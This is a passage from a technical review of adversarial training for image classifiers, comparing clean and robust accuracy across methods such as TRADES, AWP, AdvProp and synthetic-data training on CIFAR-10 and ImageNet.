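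| WRN-50-2 | 76.97% | 75.82% (1.2) | 74.65% (2.3) | 72.35% (4.6) | 68.41% (8.6) | 60.82% (16.2) |

For ResNet-50 at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, clean accuracy drops by 11.9 points. The drop is 1.5 times as large for the smaller ResNet-18 and about a quarter smaller for the wider network. Larger networks also lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Each time the perturbation budget ε doubles between 0.5/255 and 8/255, ResNet-50's drop in clean accuracy grows by a factor of about 1.8. An ImageNet drop is therefore nearly meaningless without its budget. At 8/255, ResNet-50 loses 21.3 points, more than the 16.6 points that the deeper ResNet-152 lost at 16/255 when trained against targeted attacks.

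Salman and colleagues also trained networks against perturbations limited by their ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. The smallest of these budgets had no measurable effect on clean accuracy. For WRN-50-2, accuracy was 77.26% at ε = 0.03 and 76.97% at ε = 0, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. At ε = 3, they trained ten architectures:

| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 3 (ℓ2) | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
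|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-4 | 77.91% | 69.67% | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% | 66.12% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% | 65.92% | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| WRN-50-2 | 76.97% | 66.90% | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 62.83% | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| VGG-16 | 73.66% | 56.78% | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 53.12% | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26% | 50.05% | 15.2 | 1.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% | 42.87% | 21.4 | 1.6 |
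| MNASNet | 60.97% | 41.03% | 19.9 | 1.5 |

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the ten architectures by 8 to 21 points, but it multiplied every network's error rate by between 1.4 and 1.6. The three CIFAR-10 networks of 2017 and 2018 followed the same pattern with a higher factor, 2.6 to 2.8, and the ten architectures here make that pattern more convincing. At this fixed budget, most of the variation in the drop reflects how many errors the network made before adversarial training.

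The loss in clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet in percentage points, but larger on CIFAR-10 as a ratio of error rates. At 8/255, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 21.3 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and by 7.9 points for the wide network of 2017 on CIFAR-10, but it multiplied the error rate by 1.9 on ImageNet and by 2.6 on CIFAR-10.

The robust networks scored lower on ImageNet but did better on at least one other task. Salman and colleagues froze each ResNet-50 and trained only a new final layer to classify CIFAR-10 images. The undefended network reached 78.16% accuracy, and the one adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 93.35%.

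### The same networks against other baselines

Three years later, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), Liu, Dong and colleagues remeasured the clean accuracy of several of these networks for ARES-Bench, their comparison of 55 ImageNet models. They included a ResNet-50 from robustness, a software library that Mądry's group at MIT released in 2019.

| Robust network | Clean accuracy | Undefended network of the same type | Drop |
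|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, robustness library | 62.9% | 75.9% | 13.0 |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 64.2% | 75.9% | 11.7 |
| WRN-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 68.8% | 81.5% | 12.7 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising, Xie, Wu and colleagues | 65.4% | 78.2% | 12.8 |

The ResNet-50 measurements agree closely across papers. Liu and colleagues measured 64.2% clean accuracy for Salman and colleagues' network, compared with 63.86% in the original paper, and their undefended ResNet-50 is within 0.2 points of those in the 2019 and 2020 papers. At 4/255, clean accuracy dropped 11.9 points with two-step or three-step PGD and 20.6 points with single-step training over 15 epochs. Because the undefended networks all started from about 76%, such differences come from how the researchers trained the robust networks.

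The opposite happened for WRN-50-2. Its drop rose from 8.6 points to 12.7, although the robust network is the same and its accuracy barely moved. The drop rose because Liu and colleagues compared the robust network with an undefended one trained with a better recipe, which reaches 81.5%, 4.5 points more than Salman and colleagues got from the same architecture. This comparison also hides the benefit of width. The wide network loses more accuracy than the ResNet-50 by the new figures, but 3.4 points less by the matched ones.

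The denoising network's loss of clean accuracy fell instead, from 13.8 points to 12.8, because the undefended ResNet-152 in ARES-Bench is slightly less accurate than the one the network's makers trained and has no denoising blocks.

### AdvProp: adversarial images that raise clean accuracy

Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 explanation, that adversarial examples act as a regularizer, left open whether a better method could use them to improve clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced such a method, AdvProp, in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They argued that clean accuracy falls because clean and adversarial images have different statistics inside the network, and batch normalization handles the mixture poorly.

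That component is batch normalization, a layer that rescales the network's intermediate values using their mean and variance over the current batch. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, the mean and variance match neither kind. AdvProp therefore keeps a separate set of normalization layers for each kind and shares all the other weights. Training minimizes the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. At test time, AdvProp discards the normalization layers for adversarial images.

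"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" compared AdvProp with ordinary training and with the older practice of training on clean and adversarial images through shared normalization layers. The ResNet experiments used five-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
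| Mixed, shared normalization | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| AdvProp | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest standard member of a family of Google networks, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Mixing with shared layers reached 85.1%, so the separate layers matter most for networks with less capacity. The smallest EfficientNet did best with the weakest attack, at 1/255, while EfficientNet-B7 gained slightly from stronger attacks and reached 85.3% at 6/255. AdvProp also required much more computation than ordinary training. In the follow-up study *Fast AdvProp* (2022), it reached only 66.8% when its training was cut to 15 epochs to match the ordinary computing budget.

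AdvProp does not show that a network can become robust to attack without losing clean accuracy, because Xie, Tan and colleagues did not report accuracy under adversarial attack. They tested other kinds of robustness, and EfficientNet-B7 improved on all three tests: its error on images with added noise, blur and similar damage fell from 59.4 to 52.9 on a standard scale, its accuracy on a set of unusually hard photographs rose from 37.7% to 44.7%, and its accuracy on images with altered textures rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. None of these tests involves an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation. The final network also uses the normalization layers that saw only clean images, and it was never trained to withstand attacks in that configuration.

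## 2019–2022: better CIFAR-10 recipes raised robustness more than clean accuracy

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 44% to nearly 58% with no training images beyond the standard 50,000. Clean accuracy changed much less, and most of the improved networks were one or two points less accurate on clean images than the one Mądry and colleagues released in 2017.

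### TRADES: a loss with an adjustable weight

Plain PGD training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up, apart from the budget ε itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They started by splitting a network's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. Zhang and colleagues use an invented problem to show how the two can conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates from one strip of width ε to the next. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next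 strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Their loss function, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\big\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for image x. The cross-entropy loss, CE, penalizes wrong answers on clean images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, so the KL term penalizes any change in the network's output under attack, even if the original answer was wrong. The weight β balances the two terms.

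Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ten values of β and tested each version with 20-step PGD. Half of the results are below.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0.

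The main TRADES results are for a WideResNet-34-10, which reached 95.29% clean accuracy without a defence. Trained with β = 1, it had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD. With β = 6, it had 84.92% and 56.61%. Clean accuracy therefore dropped by 6.7 or 10.4 points, depending on β. RobustBench lists the β = 6 version, whose accuracy falls to 53.08% under AutoAttack.

### Early stopping

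Some of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from when training ended. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide network with plain PGD for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training while the network kept improving on perturbed training images, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

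Clean accuracy did not overfit, rising from 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked to 86.6% at the end of training. Stopping at the peak instead of the end raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5. For TRADES, stopping early raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9.

Rice and colleagues then stopped plain PGD training at its best epoch, as judged on the test images. The resulting model reached 57.7% accuracy under Zhang and colleagues' attack, slightly more than TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training.

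Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They used early stopping for both methods, chose the epoch on separate validation images, and tested with a stronger set of attacks, including two of the four in AutoAttack. All the networks below are WideResNet-28-10s.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
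|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD at 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Plain PGD at 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES at 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |

TRADES was 1.1 points more robust than plain PGD training and 2.1 points less accurate on clean images. Plain PGD training with a 20% larger perturbation budget gave almost the same robustness as TRADES, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The TRADES loss seems to trade clean accuracy for robustness at about the same rate as a larger budget.

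When Gowal and colleagues repeated plain PGD training ten times, clean accuracy varied by ±1.20 points and robust accuracy by ±0.23. A one-point difference in clean accuracy between two robust networks may therefore be due to chance.

Early stopping soon became a default. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a network trained without generated images still had to stop at epoch 86 of 400.

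### Weight perturbation, weight averaging and augmentation

Early stopping avoids overfitting by leaving training unfinished. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), researchers tried to remove the overfitting instead. They had trained a small network for the full 200 epochs and found that it was right on 84% of perturbed training images but only 43% of perturbed test images. The networks with the smallest gaps of this kind were also the ones whose adversarial loss changed least when the researchers moved the weights slightly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains for this stability directly:

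1. Perturb the images with PGD, as usual.
2. Move the weights a small step in the direction that most increases the loss on those images. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the step could change each layer by at most 0.5% of its size.
3. Compute the gradient for the weights from this worse position.
4. Go back to the original weights and apply the update there.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds about 8% to the training time. The researchers added it to three training methods on a WideResNet-34-10. One of them, MART, is related to TRADES and treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

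| Method | Clean accuracy | With AWP | AutoAttack accuracy | With AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points, and clean accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction. Later experiments in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) traced most of the gain to a reduction in robust overfitting and showed that larger weight perturbations lowered robust accuracy.

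Weight averaging is simpler. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and tested the network with that average. This raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, about as much as switching to TRADES did. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

They then combined weight averaging with TRADES, a smoother activation function and a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights compared with 36 million for a WideResNet-28-10. That network reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same recipe with a smaller WideResNet-34-20 gave 85.64% and 56.86%, so the larger network was slightly more robust but no more accurate on clean images.

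In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that neither cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, nor mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, improved much on early stopping. Stronger data augmentation helped in later recipes, which combined it with weight averaging. The most accurate network in the table below comes from a 2022 paper on augmentation.

### Eight networks on RobustBench

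All the networks below trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The drop is relative to the 94.78% clean accuracy of the undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, and robust accuracy is the lowest known figure for each network. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which estimates the boundary error.

| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Drop | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
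|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 7.6 | 44.04% | 43.1 |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 9.9 | 53.08% | 31.8 |
| Early stopping, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 9.4 | 53.42% | 31.9 |
| TRADES with AWP, 2020 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 9.4 | 56.17% | 29.2 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 9.5 | 57.14% | 28.2 |
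| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, 2021 | WideResNet-34-20 | 86.43% | 8.4 | 54.39% | 32.0 |
| *LAS-AT*, 2022 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.66% | 9.1 | 57.61% | 28.1 |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, 2022 | WideResNet-34-10 | 88.71% | 6.1 | 57.81% | 30.9 |

Robust accuracy rose by 13.8 points from the first row to the last, while the drop in clean accuracy stayed between 6 and 10 points. Six of the seven later networks are less accurate on clean images than the 2017 network. Nearly all of the progress came from protecting images that the networks already classified correctly, which cut boundary error by 11 to 15 points.

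Robust accuracy rises from 44.04% to 57.81% across the four WideResNet-34-10s in the table, so larger networks don't explain the improvement. The baseline may understate the later drops in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' undefended WideResNet-34-10 was half a percentage point more accurate than RobustBench's undefended network. Weight averaging and stronger augmentation also tend to help ordinary training, so an undefended network trained with the 2022 recipe would probably beat the 94.78% baseline.

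Progress then slowed for networks trained without extra images. As of April 2026, the most robust of these on the leaderboard was a WideResNet-34-20 published in 2024, with 86.10% clean accuracy and 58.09% robust accuracy, less than one percentage point above the robust accuracy of the best one from 2020.

### Could the gains have gone to clean accuracy?

Researchers could have used the better recipes to recover clean accuracy while keeping the robustness of 2017, and some of their experiments show that this was partly possible. Gowal and colleagues changed plain PGD training so that the attack maximized the change in the network's prediction instead of the loss on the correct label. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21%, and robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.53%. The resulting network was smaller than the one released in 2017, but its clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher and its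 robust accuracy 4.5 points higher.

Most tuning instead favored robustness. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, pointed out that a network is robust on an image only if its answer is both correct and stable, meaning that no allowed perturbation changes it. They trained 34-layer networks of three widths with TRADES. At β = 6, the widest was 8.6 points more accurate on clean images than the narrowest, but the share of images on which its answer was stable was 2.1 points lower. They therefore recommended a larger β for wide networks.

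For the WideResNet-34-10, raising β from 6 to 18 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.18% to 56.43% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.90% to 82.21%. The higher β used part of the network's extra width for robustness instead of clean accuracy.

The exchange rate also depends on the size of the network. Wu and colleagues tried a version of plain PGD training with a weight on the extra loss caused by the attack, where a weight of 1 gives the ordinary method. Doubling the weight had opposite effects on narrow and wide networks:

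| Network | Weight | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-1 | 1 | 77.30% | 47.99% |
| WideResNet-34-1 | 2 | 69.67% | 47.44% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1 | 85.62% | 50.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2 | 85.41% | 55.78% |

The narrow network lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy and became no more robust. The wide one gained 5.7 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy, although PGD probably overestimates that gain. This fits the 2017 argument that a network needs spare capacity to become robust without losing much clean accuracy.

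In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021), Cui, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the drop in clean accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and their labels, together with a WideResNet-34-10 on adversarial images. The WideResNet learned to match the scores that the ResNet-18 gave to the clean version of each image, so it never used the labels directly. Adding an ordinary classification loss for the WideResNet lowered its accuracy under PGD by two points.

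This method beat TRADES on both clean accuracy (88.22% against 84.92%) and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD (57.55% against 56.61%). Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES (52.86% against 53.08%), but its clean accuracy was still 3.3 points higher. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-20 trained with this method has 88.70% clean accuracy and 53.57% robust accuracy, compared with 85.34% and 53.42% for the early-stopped network of the same architecture. At nearly equal robustness, the drop in clean accuracy therefore shrank from 9.4 points to 6.1. The new method's perturbation budget was 7.9/255 instead of 8/255, but that difference is too small to explain the gain.

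Researchers could recover about three points of clean accuracy without losing the robustness they had gained since 2017. The 2022 augmentation recipe matched the clean accuracy of Cui and colleagues' wider network and was 4.2 points more robust.

### Small drops with little robustness

Several networks from 2019 and 2020 had much smaller drops but did poorly under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Drop | AutoAttack accuracy |
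|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 1.0 | 0.26% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 2.0 | 29.35% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 3.3 | 34.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 4.5 | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 4.8 | 36.64% |

RobustBench lists three more networks of this kind, with clean accuracies between 89% and 91% and robust accuracy below 1.4%. Together, these eight are the only defended networks on the leaderboard that exceed 89% clean accuracy without extra training images, and none is as robust as the network from 2017.

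The Jacobian network is close to an undefended one. The other four in the table do resist attacks, and seem to make the usual trade of some robustness for higher clean accuracy. TRADES with β = 0.1 gave a similar result on a ResNet-18, with 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% under PGD. In 2019 it was therefore possible to keep the drop in clean accuracy at 8/255 to two or three points by accepting about 30% robust accuracy.

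All eight networks predate the 2022 recipes. The leaderboard has no network trained on the 50,000 images with a modern recipe and tuned for 91% or 92% clean accuracy, so it doesn't show how much robustness such a network would keep.

### Small networks in 2026

Recent work on small networks still finds gains of about a point. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at training images that a network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of only a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. They varied how strongly they perturbed these images during training, which changed clean accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images sharply reduced robustness.

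Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker perturbations for the borderline images. It also adds a term to the loss that takes two augmented copies of an image, perturbs both and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should match the blend of its predictions for the two unperturbed copies. A variant, RAAT++, uses a loss closer to MART's. The results are averages of three runs:

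| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Plain PGD | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT++ | 82.80% | 52.10% |

On the ResNet-18, RAAT improved clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.2. On the WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was unchanged and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points, so RAAT was about as robust as TRADES and had 2.2 points more clean accuracy. RAAT++ lost 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy compared with plain PGD training.

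Wang and colleagues also added their method to a stronger existing recipe with weight averaging. On a variant of ResNet-18, the combination reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy. Plain PGD training with weight averaging gave 83.50% and 49.89%, so here too robustness rose and clean accuracy fell slightly.

The clean accuracy of the plain PGD baseline varies more between research groups than RAAT changes it. For a WideResNet-28-10 with early stopping, Gowal and colleagues measured 84.85% clean accuracy in 2020 and Wang and colleagues measured 87.49% in 2026, with nearly identical robust accuracy (50.80% and 50.96%). The drop from the same 94.78% is 9.9 or 7.3 points, even though the method, architecture and training images are the same.

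## 2019–2026: extra and synthetic training images on CIFAR-10

Between 2017 and 2022, training recipes improved, but the drop in clean accuracy remained 6 to 10 points for most robust networks trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone. Adding more training images cut the drop to 1.1 points by 2024 and also raised robust accuracy.

### Real photographs, then generated ones

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They labelled each one using a network trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

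Gowal and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2020, when they trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs. The photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank from 9.5 points to 3.7.

Suitable extra photographs are not always available, so researchers began to generate images with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) trained one set of networks with real extra photographs and another with a million synthetic images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used up to 100 million synthetic images. *Better Diffusion Models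 Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) modified the WideResNet architecture. The most robust network on the leaderboard is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

The table uses RobustBench figures and measures each drop in clean accuracy from the leaderboard's undefended WideResNet-28-10, which scores 94.78%. The leaderboard shows which networks used extra real photographs, but not how many.

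| Work | Extra images | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | real | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 5.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | real | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 3.7 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | real | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 2.6 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 6.2 |
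| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 6.0 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1.5 |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 1.5 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.1 |

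In 2021, extra synthetic images improved clean accuracy much less than extra real photographs did. With the same architecture, Rebuffi and colleagues' network was 3.7 points less accurate on clean images when the extra images were synthetic. Increasing the number of synthetic images from one million to 100 million barely raised clean accuracy. The 2023 network was more accurate on clean images than the best network trained with extra real photographs, and it used 50 million synthetic images, half as many as the largest 2021 set.

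The 2017 network released by Mądry and colleagues made about 2.5 times as many errors on clean images as the undefended reference network, while the 2024 network made 1.2 times as many.

A small drop in clean accuracy is possible without the largest training budget. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) used a WideResNet-28-10 and 10 million synthetic images. That network has 93.69% clean accuracy, within 0.01 points of the top network, but its robust accuracy is 63.89%, almost ten points below the top network's.

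### Making, labelling and mixing the synthetic images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used this procedure:

1. Take a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. The model accepts a class as input, so a request for "frog" produces a picture of a frog. Each picture takes 20 denoising steps.
2. Use the requested class as the label.
3. For a set of one million, generate five million images and score each with an undefended WideResNet-28-10. In every class, keep the 20% with the highest scores. For larger sets, keep everything.
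4. Fill each training batch with a fixed mixture. With one million synthetic images, 30% of the batch is real and 70% synthetic. With more, the split is 20% and 80%.
5. Perturb all the images with ten-step PGD and train with the TRADES loss at β = 5, using weight averaging.

An epoch still means 50,000 images, however many synthetic ones are available, so the computation per epoch stays the same. The researchers could therefore vary the number of synthetic images while keeping the training length at 400 epochs:

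| Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Drop | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 10.2 | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 8.6 | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 6.6 | 58.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 5.1 | 59.91% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 4.0 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 3.7 | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 3.5 | 64.53% |

Nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy came from the first million images. The researchers suggested that a WideResNet-28-10 is too small to use more. Training length also sets a limit, because 400 epochs at 35,000 synthetic images each use at most 14 million of the 50 million. With 20 million images and larger batches, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58% and AutoAttack accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

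Clean accuracy also depends on image quality, usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. A million images made in only five denoising steps, with an FID of 35.5, gave 88.92% clean accuracy, while a million made in 20 steps, with an FID of 1.8, gave 91.12%. The source of the labels made a similar difference. When the diffusion model took no class as input and a separate classifier labelled its images, clean accuracy was 89.76%. The 2021 papers used that labelling method and an older diffusion model with an FID of about 3.3.

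Clean accuracy also varies less between training runs when synthetic images are used. It varied by ±0.15 points across five runs, compared with the ±1.20 points that Gowal and colleagues measured for plain PGD training without extra images.

Synthetic images also change the effect of the TRADES weight β. With a million of them, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0 point. Raising β from 5 to 8 lowered both accuracies. With only the original images, robust accuracy kept rising as β increased.

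The undefended network that scored the images has the same architecture as the RobustBench reference but a higher clean accuracy, 96.15%. The best WideResNet-28-10 from the 2023 paper has 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 3.7 points below that network and 2.3 points below the RobustBench reference. Neither comparison is matched, because RobustBench lists no undefended network trained on the same synthetic images.

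### What larger budgets would buy

The 2024 network came out of an experiment on how far larger training budgets can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, and each network used almost every image only once. From these 238 training runs they fitted formulas for the test loss. For images of perfect quality, one of them is

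$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains when both grow without limit. The fit gave a = 0.24, b = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

Because these exponents are small, halving the first term takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with N × D, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level robustness would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024.

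The constant E sets a ceiling on robust accuracy. They found that robust accuracy falls almost linearly as the loss L rises, following about 1.26 − 0.75L, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to 90%. The formula doesn't predict the drop in clean accuracy, because the loss combines errors on clean and attacked images and they converted it only into robust accuracy.

The extra computation added little clean accuracy. The best network trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It was 3.0 points more robust than the WideResNet-70-16 of 2023 but only 0.4 points more accurate on clean images. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights used the same computation as the 2023 network, which has 267 million. It was 0.9 points more robust than that network and 0.1 points less accurate on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network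 with only synthetic images in its training batches, and it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

### Perturbations that change what an image shows

To find out whether the 90% ceiling came from a flaw in the formula or a property of the test, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network also got about 630 of these wrong without an attack. Three members of the research group and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the originals.

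On average, the people were 25 points less accurate on the attacked images. The researchers treated an image as still valid if at least two of the four people who classified it gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some were unrecognizable. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the perturbed picture seemed to show an object of another class.

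If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. This estimate is rough because it is based on three colleagues who knew the dataset, and the attack targeted the network rather than them.

These results complicate the argument Yang and colleagues made in 2020 from the distances between CIFAR-10 images, because a perturbation of 8/255 can make people see another class without reproducing any actual image of that class. A classifier that always agreed with people would have perfect clean accuracy but fail the robustness test on those images. Removing the 727 images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

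Adversarial training may also lower clean accuracy when the attack changes what an image shows but the image keeps its original label. In one example, the ten-step PGD attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the image was still labeled "horse". A network trained on many such images may start to call some real dogs horses. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from training, but they did not measure how this would affect clean accuracy.

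### Results newer than the leaderboard

RobustBench, as stored in April 2026, listed no CIFAR-10 network newer than 2024, but more accurate networks have appeared since.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small patches and learns how they relate. Their best robust accuracy was 74.97%. Their ViT-B/2, a medium-sized transformer with patches two pixels wide, had a third as many weights as the WideResNet-70-16 and was more robust. Trained with 50 million synthetic images, it had 94.35% clean accuracy, a drop of 0.4 points, and 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack.

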